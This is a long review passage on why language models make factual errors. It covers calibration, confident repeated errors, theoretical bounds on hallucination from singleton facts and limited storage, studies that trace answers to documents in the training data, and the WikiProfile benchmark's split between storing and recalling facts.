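On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct placed more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range. The improvement seems to come from the thinking itself, because confidence became more accurate as the thinking went on and less accurate when the researchers removed passages in which the model considered alternatives. But some thinking models, including both in the table, rarely assessed their confidence until the researchers forced them to, so ordinary users may not get the full benefit. On the harder questions, both thinking models still had calibration errors of about 20 points.

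Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how often its answers to the same question agreed. They found that pretrained models became underconfident on school mathematics when they reasoned step by step. The most common final answer was almost always right, even though many individual attempts went wrong. They saw no such underconfidence on TriviaQA or SimpleQA.

### Confident errors that repeat

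Comparing repeated answers can reveal a false one only if the answer changes between attempts. If a model has a 40% chance of giving a particular wrong name, it will give that name five times in a row about 1% of the time. If the chance is 95%, it will do so about 77% of the time, and the agreement will look like evidence that the name is right.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of this kind on questions that models could otherwise answer. They tested versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They put three worked examples before each question and collected the model's most likely answer and five random samples. They classed a question as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. On TriviaQA, the three main models got all six right on about 66% of the questions and none right on about 30%.

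The researchers then changed the prompt and looked for wrong answers to the questions each model had got right six times. They sorted errors by knowledge and by certainty:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Six right answers earlier | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| No right answers earlier | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Even harmless changes to the prompt caused some errors. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Depending on the model and prompt, 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA answers and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions answers became wrong.

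Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty. The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. By semantic entropy, the closest of the three to agreement between answers, 11% of the pretrained Mistral model's errors on known TriviaQA questions had high certainty, compared with 23% for its post-trained version. This increase is consistent with the loss of calibration in other studies.

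These percentages apply to a small group of errors. The pretrained Mistral model gave a confident wrong answer despite knowing the correct one on well under 1% of all TriviaQA questions. It gave six wrong answers to 32% of the questions, so missing or inaccessible knowledge was a much more common problem.

The test for knowledge is also imperfect. The five random samples used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a 70% to 30% split becomes about 84% to 16%. At a temperature of 1, fewer questions would probably have produced six identical results. Even six failures don't prove that a model lacks a fact. The researchers also deliberately induced the errors they studied, so errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

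This result means that repeated sampling will miss some errors no matter how many samples are drawn. Methods that had the model abstain when its certainty was low worked well on errors in general but poorly on confident ones. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check also missed roughly a third of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers on SimpleQA.

Rewording the question may catch some of the errors that repetition misses. In *HACK*, confident errors recurred across prompts more often than other errors, but the overlap between any two kinds of prompt was only about 13% to 41% on Natural Questions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording directly with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Of the questions the models first got wrong, they answered 62% correctly under at least one rewording, instruction or sampling setting. They stayed wrong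 on another 36% throughout, with no sign of doubt. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" shrank that group to 4%, mostly because the models expressed uncertainty at least once.

Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the remaining errors on average, though results varied widely. Methods that use signals inside the network did best, and methods that rely on an answer's wording did worst, since a confident false answer contains no verbal clue that it is wrong.

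## The statistical argument that trained models will state falsehoods

Pretraining tends to leave a model well calibrated. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that, for some kinds of fact, a calibrated model must state falsehoods at a minimum rate that depends on its training text, even if every sentence in that text is true. The proof covers arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from any rule or pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and abstentions.

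Birthdays are their main example. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

To see why the proof works, suppose that 20% of the birthday statements people write are about someone whose birthday is missing from the training text. A model that imitates this writing accurately will also produce such statements about 20% of the time. Nearly all of them will be wrong, because the model can only guess and 364 of the 365 possible dates are false. It could write "I don't know" instead, but a pretrained model does that only about as often as the people who wrote its training text did, and most of them knew the birthdays they were writing about.

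### From judging statements to generating them

The formal argument compares generating text with an easier task, deciding whether a given text is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task, by accepting the texts to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that if this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors. The theorem uses these quantities:

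- *V* is the set of plausible texts that are valid, including "I don't know", and *E* is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in each.
- *p* is the distribution of the writing that the model trains on. The proof assumes that this writing contains no errors.
- *q* is the model's own distribution, so *q*(*x*) is the probability that it generates the text *x*.
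- *g* is the generation error, the total probability that the model gives to texts in *E*.
- *T* is the set of texts that the classifier accepts, which are those with *q*(*x*) above 1/|*E*|.
- *m* is the classifier's error rate on a test in which half the texts come from *p* and half are random picks from *E*.
- δ is the miscalibration, |*q*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts in *T* and how often they occur in real writing.

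The theorem is:

*g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and the first is to accept a false text. It accepts a text only if the model generates that text with a probability above 1/|*E*|, and each false text makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to *g* as to *m*.

The classifier's other mistake is to reject a valid text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of real writing consists of valid texts that the classifier rejects. Real writing is half of the test, so these texts add 15 percentage points to *m*. If δ is zero, the classifier must also reject 30% of the model's output. Very little of that rejected output can be valid, because the model gives each rejected text a probability of at most 1/|*E*| and there are only |*V*| valid texts. The rest must be false, so 15 points of classification error again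 imply nearly 30 points of generation error.

The size of *m* depends on the kind of statement. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so *m* is low and the theorem doesn't require many spelling mistakes. An unseen birthday follows no pattern, so the classifier does no better than chance, *m* is about one half, and nearly every such date that the model generates must be wrong. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so a low *m* does not guarantee that a model generates few errors.

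### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

If a model generates the texts in *T* too often or too rarely, a simple correction would reduce its pretraining loss, as it would if the model were overconfident in its answers to questions. The correction multiplies the probability of every text in *T* by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. Kalai and colleagues show that, for a very small correction, the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ, so such a correction can reduce the loss unless δ is zero.

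This is a weak form of calibration, because it compares the model with real writing at only one probability threshold. A constant model, which gives every text the same probability, would also have a δ of zero but would produce mostly nonsense. Kalai and Vempala's original theorem uses a stricter form, which groups statements by the probability the model gives them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that a constant model counts as calibrated if all statements are in one group, and that finer groups force a calibrated model closer to the true distribution.

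The argument for a small δ applies only to base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. The version of DeepSeek-V3 that gave the three birthdays was a chat assistant, so its answers illustrate the theorem but don't test it.

### Facts that appear exactly once

Nobody can count the facts missing from a training text, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often new statements will involve them. Suppose a tiny training text has ten birthday statements, of which five are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and one each comes from the obituaries of two other people. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of statements, here 2/10, or 20%. If someone hides one of the ten statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it concerns a person who doesn't appear in the other nine. A new birthday statement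 is much like the hidden one, so about 20% of new statements should be about people the text doesn't cover.

The rate is a share of statements, not of people. Half of the people in this example appear only once. Kalai and colleagues don't make this distinction clear when they describe a case in which 20% of "birthday facts" appear once.

Their theorem on arbitrary facts assumes that each question has a single right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. Let *s* be the singleton rate, *N* the number of training items and *w* the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

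*g* ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The term 2/*w* is |*V*|/|*E*| from the first theorem, since each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The next term accounts for randomness in which facts appear in the training text. For birthdays, *w* is 364. The table shows the result when δ is zero. All figures except the number of items are in percent or percentage points.

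| Singleton rate | Training items | 2/*w* | Allowance for chance | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 million | 0.5 | 1.5 | 18.0 |
| 20 | 1 million | 0.5 | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 100 million | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

In the last row the bound is below zero, so it gives no information. Even with ten billion items, a singleton rate of 1% would give a lower bound of only 0.3% on the error. The researchers' rule of thumb, that a singleton rate of 20% means hallucination on at least 20% of birthdays, leaves out these corrections.

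The bound can't be much higher than this in general. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated method that memorises every birthday in the training text and picks a random date for anyone else. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million items, its error is very likely at most about 20.1%.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem assumes error-free training text, a single way to state each fact, and questions that arise in the same proportions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail, in which case the theorem's minimum error rate would still hold. This is plausible for errors in the training text, since a model can copy them.

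Kalai and Vempala were less sure that real-world conditions only make hallucination worse. Their theorem assumes at most one fact per document, and they conceded that a model might hallucinate less if its documents contained several. They also noted that many facts are partly predictable. For example, a person's name often hints at their country of birth, so a model can guess better than the theorem assumes.

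The theorem's error rate also isn't comparable with scores on recall tests. It weights each question by how often that question comes up in the training text, so questions about a few celebrities may account for much of the total weight, whereas tests such as FACTS Parametric favour less common topics.

### Facts that were in the training text

The theorem doesn't explain why a model would get a fact wrong if the fact was in its training text. The singletons are in the training text too, and they matter only because they help estimate how many other facts are not. In the proof, Kalai and colleagues state that a model could answer every question covered in its training text perfectly by memorising the answers. The calibrated method with an error of 20.1% does this, even for birthdays that appear only once.

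The singleton bound can't by itself explain why a model would name the wrong harmonica player for *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia credits Tommy Morgan on two pages, and if the training text included either of them, it contained the fact.

Models are also notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most titles should appear several times in a large training text. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so its title appears on personal web pages, in indexes and in other publications. When the researchers asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, which he completed in 2001, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different wrong titles and dated it to 2002, 2005 and 2007.

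Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model could cause invented references. They count a model as poor if models of its type cannot represent something well, or if training has produced a bad example of the type. For the first case, they replace *m* in the first theorem with the lowest classification error that any model of that type can achieve.

A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, is one example. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model can't tell them apart and must be wrong at least half the time. Counting letters is a more recent example. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, probably because it receives text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which generates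 reasoning before it answers, spelled the word out and found one.

In both examples, it is clear what the model cannot represent. For forgotten facts, the theorem gives no minimum error rate, because nobody has worked out the lowest possible classification error for a modern network's memory of biographies. The label "poor model" classifies such an error but doesn't explain how it arose.

### Limits on storage

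Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as another possible cause of invented references. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles in the world, but those parameters must also encode everything else it has learned.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, turned this suggestion into a bound. They consider *N* questions with *K* possible answers each, where the right answers are random. A learner sees the answers to *M* of the questions and can store *B* bits of information about them. Storing one answer perfectly takes log₂ *K* bits, which is about 3.3 bits if there are ten possible answers. If the learner has fewer bits per fact, it must make some errors. Its overall error rate is at least:

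(*M*/*N*) × *d*(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*) × (1 − 1/*K*)

Here *d*(*r*) is the lowest possible error rate on the seen facts when the learner has *r* bits for each. The first part of the formula covers facts that the learner has seen but stored imperfectly, and the second covers guesses about unseen facts.

If each question has ten possible answers, a learner with 160 bits of storage that has seen 50 facts can get about 99% of them right. If it spreads the same 160 bits over 500 facts, it will get at least 65% of them wrong. Its error across all 5,000 questions still falls slightly, from 89.1% to 87.5%, because it has some information about more of them. More training text can therefore make a model less reliable on the facts it has seen while improving its overall score.

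Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught random facts to Qwen3 and DeepSeek models by training a small set of added parameters. Errors on the taught facts rose as the number of facts grew, and with more added parameters, it took more facts before errors rose. A DeepSeek model began to get reworded questions wrong before direct ones. But the researchers couldn't say how many bits the added parameters held, so they tested only the direction of the effect. Their theory also assumes that the learner must answer every question, whereas a real model can abstain.

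Large models may not be short of space. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), so the dates for a million people would fit in about one megabyte, not counting the names. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that the space available for random facts may be much smaller than the total. Language and reasoning reduce the training loss more than isolated details do, so they take precedence. Common facts may also crowd out rare ones, according to some of the work that *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) reviews.

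Guo and Li also address why a model with limited memory would state falsehoods confidently when it could forget instead. They remove the problem of missing facts by treating every claim outside a known list as false. The model must then classify claims as on or off the list, and false claims vastly outnumber true ones. They proved that, when log loss measures the error, the most efficient use of memory is to assign high confidence to every true claim and the same high confidence to some of the false ones. No confidence threshold could separate these false claims from the true ones.

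Their theorem also gives the memory a model needs to avoid such mistakes. A model that accepts every true claim and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the false ones needs about log₂(1/*f*) bits per fact. Wrongly accepting 1% of false claims takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and each halving of that rate takes one more bit. At 1%, the model would accept a person's true birthday along with three or four of the 364 wrong dates.

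Small networks trained on random strings behaved much as the theory predicts, and so did larger pretrained models that Guo and Li trained further on invented identifiers and real book numbers. But the theory is about judging claims one at a time, while a question about a birthday implies that exactly one date is right. The theory is a plausible explanation for confident errors about facts in the training text, but it doesn't show that this is why real models make them.

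### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, then generated 10,000 of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration also rose.

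Bigram models are a weak test of the effect of missing facts because they are poor models that can produce falsehoods even when every fact was in the training data. After the genre "Drama", for example, a bigram model can continue with the year of any drama, which joins two true records into a false one. Miao and Kearns found that models that used more of the preceding items hallucinated less.

They also trained four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. But the amount of training text was fixed, so lowering the singleton rate also meant repeating many of the biographies more often. Repetition makes a fact easier to store, so the experiment can't separate the effect of missing facts from that of limited storage.

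To make calibration worse on purpose, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of T5-Small, the smallest model. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, consistent with the theorem, which allows a less calibrated model to hallucinate less. Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chat models. Only early repetition reduced it in those models, by 8% to 10%.

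These falls were in biographies that the models wrote without a prompt. When the researchers asked T5-Small for a particular detail about a named person, the repetition left its error rate about the same, while ordinary training kept slowly reducing it. So the method did not help with the kind of question used to test recall.

Kalai and colleagues describe these findings as largely confirming their theory. Miao and Kearns claim only that the three quantities are related as the theorem suggests, because the exact relationship varied with the model and the data. Kalai and Vempala reviewed Miao and Kearns's published article, so it wasn't a fully independent check of their work.

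### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala wrote that their paper should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", despite its title. The theorem applies to calibrated models, and post-training can reduce false statements at the expense of calibration. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of human writing.

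*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that hallucination is inevitable for any model. Its first proof lists all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the "truth" so that it differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this correctly for every program, so any model that always outputs yes or no must make infinitely many mistakes.

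These proofs have little bearing on questions about session musicians. The first uses a truth constructed to contradict each model, and would count "I don't know" as an error if the model gave that output. The second doesn't allow a model to abstain. The paper also claims that every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs under a suitably chosen truth, but its printed proof has a mistake. It matches input number *k* with model number *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so it contradicts each model only once. A different numbering would repair the proof, but the objection about abstention would still apply.

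Das and Srivastava (2026) raise a more relevant challenge in *Innovation*. They found that, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid hallucination. Hallucination depends instead on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training text. They call this probability innovation. A model that never makes such statements cannot hallucinate, but one that makes them almost certainly will, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text doesn't prevent this as long as the model keeps making new statements.

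This conclusion depends on assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but many new statements follow from known facts. A model that has learned that Morgan died in June 2022 can correctly state that he didn't play at a recording session in 2023, even if nobody has written that sentence. To avoid hallucinating, a model therefore has to distinguish what it can infer from what it would have to guess, but it doesn't have to repeat only what it has read.

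## Checking whether the fact was in the training text

The simplest explanation for a false answer is that the training text never contained the right one. Outside researchers can't check this for most commercial models, but a few developers publish a model's entire training text. Researchers can search that text for documents that support the right answer, then see whether the model still gets the question wrong and whether it is more accurate when more documents support the answer.

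### Counting documents that mention the subject and the answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, checked the training text of two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found the mentions with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, so "Alighieri" also counts as Dante.

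The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. With about 10,000 such documents, it answered more than 55% correctly. The prompts included four worked examples.

A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying he was born there. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% had some relevant information, and the other 40% had none. The counts are therefore good enough to compare large groups of questions, but a question with only one or two matches may have no document that supports its answer.

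Questions about rare facts were evidently not harder in themselves. Human annotators who could see the relevant Wikipedia page agreed with one another most often on the rarest facts, and GPT-Neo models did better on rare facts than on common ones when the prompt included the right Wikipedia paragraph.

To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every matching document, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did poorly on questions with few matches, so the deletion made little difference there. The deletions removed about 30% of C4 and shortened the training by the same proportion, so some of the drop may be because the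 second model was slightly weaker overall.

The researchers also estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on the rarer facts in Natural Questions. That forecast has not held up, since Natural Questions is now saturated and no leading model is known to be close to that size.

They also ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of matching documents in each of five separately collected bodies of text. The rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in an open collection is therefore probably rare in a commercial model's training text too.

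### Missed mentions and missing text

Searching for a subject's exact name misses many mentions of it. On a page about the American football player Josh Allen, "the team" and "Buffalo" can both mean the Buffalo Bills, but "Buffalo" can also mean the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled such mentions throughout English Wikipedia using its hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what pronouns and phrases refer to. For 66% to 80% of the subjects tested, the resulting index found more correct passages than name searches did.

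A name search was less accurate when it included nicknames and ignored capital letters. As the researchers looked at more results for each subject, the share that was actually about the subject fell to 27% for this search and to 84% for a search on the full name. With the researchers' own index, the share stayed above 97%.

They also trained models with up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia alone, in some cases going through it six times. These models completed only 7.4% of PopQA's facts correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. The number of passages that mentioned both predicted accuracy better than the subject's page views, PopQA's measure of popularity.

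Counting words works less well than counting subjects and answers. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often short word sequences from each question appeared in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. These counts separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6, and the probability the model gave its own answer was a better predictor of whether it was right. *OLMoTrace*, by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), finds word-for-word matches between a model's reply and its training text within seconds. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the reply or supports it.

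A fact can also be on a Wikipedia page but missing from the version used for training. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) found in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* that widely used copies of Wikipedia often leave out bullet points, tables and information boxes. They gave Llama 3.1 8B passages from different copies and tested it on SimpleQA. It answered 59.1% correctly with a popular copy from June 2025 and 69.0% with the researchers' more complete copy from the same month. The page about the *Rockford Files* theme credits Tommy Morgan in a list of players, which a less complete copy could leave out.

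Proving that a fact is absent is even harder, because a search can always miss it. *LUMOS* (2026) avoids this problem for the open model OLMo 2 by taking its unseen questions from events after the model's release cutoff in March 2025.

### Sorting questions by whether the text supports the answer

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, added a check that a matching document really answers the question. They studied nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text, FineWeb-Edu, is public and has about 97 million educational web documents. The questions came from Natural Questions and from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Their procedure had three steps:

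1. A search engine retrieved the 100 documents whose words best matched the question.
2. A program kept the documents that contained the reference answer.
3. A language model, Qwen3-8B, read the text around the answer and judged whether it answered the question.

A question counted as supported if at least one document passed all three steps. For Natural Questions, 73.9% of questions had a document that passed the second step, and 66.2% had one that passed the third. One question that failed the third step was who Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about. The reference answer was "Rihanna", and the program had found her name in a passage about Icelandic musicians who worked with international stars.

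Some questions labelled unsupported may be supported by a document that the search ranked too low or that phrases the answer differently. But a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered only 0.8% of the unsupported Natural Questions correctly, compared with 19.6% of the supported ones, so the labels seem mostly right.

Accuracy on the supported questions rose with the number of supporting documents. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered almost no questions correctly, regardless of the number of supporting documents.

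The researchers then repeated the supported questions with about 200 words from a supporting training document in the prompt. For SQuAD, they also tried the passage each question was written about. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, as judged by another language model, for one nanochat model of each size.

| Questions and prompt | 561 million parameters | 1.9 billion | 2.2 billion |
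|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, question only | 0.8 | 22.4 | 28.3 |
| Natural Questions, with training passage | 1.8 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| SQuAD, question only | 0.2 | 17.3 | 22.8 |
| SQuAD, with training passage | 1.9 | 54.0 | 58.7 |
| SQuAD, with original passage | 8.1 | 73.6 | 77.9 |

The largest model failed on about 72% of the supported Natural Questions even though its training text contained the answers. Adding the passage with the answer to the prompt raised its accuracy by 24.5 points, so for at least that share of the questions, it could use the answer in the prompt but could not produce it from memory. Even with the passage, it failed on nearly half of the questions, which shows that these models are weak at reading as well as recall.

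Irrelevant text in the prompt made the models less accurate. A 1.9-billion-parameter model answered 22.6% of the supported Natural Questions correctly from memory, but only 19.4% when given a passage that didn't contain the answer. With the right passage alone, its accuracy was 49.2%. Adding four irrelevant passages between the right one and the question reduced this to 37.8%.

With the original SQuAD passage in the prompt, the largest model answered 77.9% of the supported questions correctly and 73.7% of the unsupported ones. Gu and colleagues conclude that knowledge from training complements the passage. But the supported questions may also be easier to answer from a passage, because they tend to be about facts that many websites state.

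### How often a model answers when its training text lacks the fact

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, studied a larger model, Pythia, with 12 billion parameters and 207 billion tokens of public training text. They searched this text in two stages for answers to TriviaQA questions. The first stage found documents that contained both the reference answer and the question's key names, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted or rejected up to 100 of them. If it rejected every matching document, the second stage retrieved the ten passages closest in meaning to the question, since a relevant passage might use different words. They labelled questions with an accepted document answerable and the others unanswerable. They discarded questions that had more than 100 matching documents if none of those checked was accepted, which removed fewer than 1% of questions.

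The test set has 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones. Some of the labels are wrong, since human annotators agreed with Llama's judgement on only 82.8% of the documents they checked. One mistaken acceptance is enough to make a question count as answerable, so the chance of a wrong label grows with the number of unsuitable documents. If Llama wrongly accepted 2% of them (an invented figure), an unanswerable question with 30 such documents would have about a 45% chance of being labelled answerable.

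The researchers told Pythia to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They published only combined scores, which imply that Pythia declined to answer about 2% of the questions. It gave wrong answers to 67% to 69% of the answerable questions and to between 63% and 100% of the unanswerable ones. The second range is wide because the scores don't show which questions Pythia declined. The test required an exact match with an accepted answer, so some of the answers marked wrong were probably right but worded differently.

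Pythia gave about 7,700 wrong answers, and only 594 questions were unanswerable, so missing facts can explain at most 8% of its errors. The singleton rate concerns only missing facts, so it has little bearing on most of these errors. Missing facts mattered more for nanochat, where unsupported questions made up about 39% of the 1.9-billion-parameter model's failures on Natural Questions. The two studies used different questions and training texts, so neither share applies directly to commercial models. But a model trained on trillions of tokens, including Wikipedia, should have fewer gaps in its training text.

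A model's failure to answer a question is also poor evidence that the fact was missing from its training text. Earlier researchers treated a question as unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. Kusuma and colleagues found that 94.7% of the questions this rule labelled unanswerable had support in Pythia's training text. Almost exactly the same share of their whole test set had such support, so the rule did hardly better than picking questions at random.

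Pythia gave its answers nearly the same probabilities for answerable and unanswerable questions, so the probabilities didn't show which facts were missing either. A well-calibrated model could show the same pattern if, like Pythia, it also got most of the answerable questions wrong.

### Giving the model its training text back

Kusuma and colleagues also built a system that searches Pythia's training text before answering. It retrieves ten passages, and a version of Pythia trained as a classifier checks whether any contains the answer. If the classifier finds none, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise, another trained version of Pythia answers using the first passage the classifier accepted. The table shows how each part changed the results, as percentages of all questions calculated from the published scores.

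| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia alone | 30 | 68 | 2 |
| With search | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| With search and classifier | 41 | 41 | 17 |
| With search, classifier and trained answerer | 52 | 31 | 17 |

Search alone raised accuracy but almost eliminated abstentions. Adding the classifier reduced wrong answers by 20 points, but it also made the system decline too many questions. The full system declined about 1,950, of which at least 1,350 were answerable, so in most cases it had either failed to retrieve a supporting passage or failed to recognise one. By contrast, Pythia abstained on only about 3% of questions after being trained, without search, to decline the unanswerable ones.

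When the researchers supplied a known supporting document instead of searching for one, documents from Pythia's training text worked better than those that came with TriviaQA. The researchers suggest that a model makes better use of documents it was trained on. Another possible reason is that Llama had judged the training documents sufficient to answer the questions, whereas TriviaQA's creators had matched documents to questions automatically.

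### Where the wrong answers come from

A search can also show whether a model copied its wrong answer from the training text. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 500 cases in which models named the wrong school or university for a senator. The correct one was often in the training text, though for the Llama models the researchers searched C4, which they only assumed was part of the training data. They also examined false claims by three models that two historical figures had met. The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models probably made the meetings up instead of repeating a false account.

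### What a high document count could mean

These studies show that models often fail on facts that were in their training text and that they recall frequent facts better, but not why frequency helps. Facts that appear in many documents are usually about popular subjects. Frequency and popularity are so closely linked that *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) measures popularity by the number of mentions in OLMo's training text. Frequent facts also appear in more varied wording and alongside more related facts, which may help a model recall them when a question is phrased in a new way.

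The wording of each mention may matter too. Gottesman and colleagues found that among facts in more than ten passages, the ones their model got right were somewhat more likely to appear with both names written out rather than replaced by a pronoun or description. The experiment that deleted documents from C4 can't separate these explanations, because it removed the repetition, the variety and the explicit names together. That would require training experiments that vary repetition and wording independently.

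Most of the models in these studies are also small or old. Fang and colleagues trained larger models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, and then let them search the datasets they had been trained on. Search substantially improved their SimpleQA scores, so without it the models had been unable to recall many facts in their training data. On MMLU, adding search was equivalent to using about five times as much training computation on average, but less than three times as much for the largest model. Larger models may therefore make fuller use of their training text, although MMLU tests reasoning as well as recall.

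## Stored facts that the model fails to recall

With WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues separate facts that a model hasn't stored from facts that it has stored but can't recall. They assume that if a model can correctly finish a sentence from a Wikipedia page, it has stored the fact in that sentence. If the model fails a plain question about that fact, they attribute the failure to recall. The test needs no access to the training text or to the network's internal activity, so it works on commercial models.

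### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

WikiProfile has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact links two details that the page mentions in a fixed order. For example, the page for the Scottish band Love and Money names the band first and then its bassist, Bobby Paterson.

Each fact has ten tasks:

- Two tasks test encoding. In one, the model receives the page's text up to the missing detail, typically about 100 words that end here in "along with bassist", and completes the sentence. In the other, a question with the same answer replaces the unfinished sentence.
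- Four questions test knowledge without that text. Two direct questions ask for the later detail (the bassist), one in wording close to the page's and one in everyday wording. Two reverse questions ask for the earlier detail (the band), again in both kinds of wording.
- Four multiple-choice tasks repeat those questions with four options each.

Each of the 13 models did every task eight times with thinking and eight times without. A model passes a task if more than half of its gradable replies are correct. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without thinking, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four questions.

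These results place each fact in one of five profiles. One such fact is that the English rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The direct questions ask where Oasis first played, and the reverse questions ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

| Profile | Completes the text about Oasis | Answers all four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
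| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

In the last profile, a model might answer correctly without having stored the fact, by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. A model that can answer where Oasis first played but cannot name the band when given the club does not count as knowing the fact.

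### Results for large and small models

The table gives the results for eight of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts. It leaves out inference without encoding, which was at most 3.2% for any model.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
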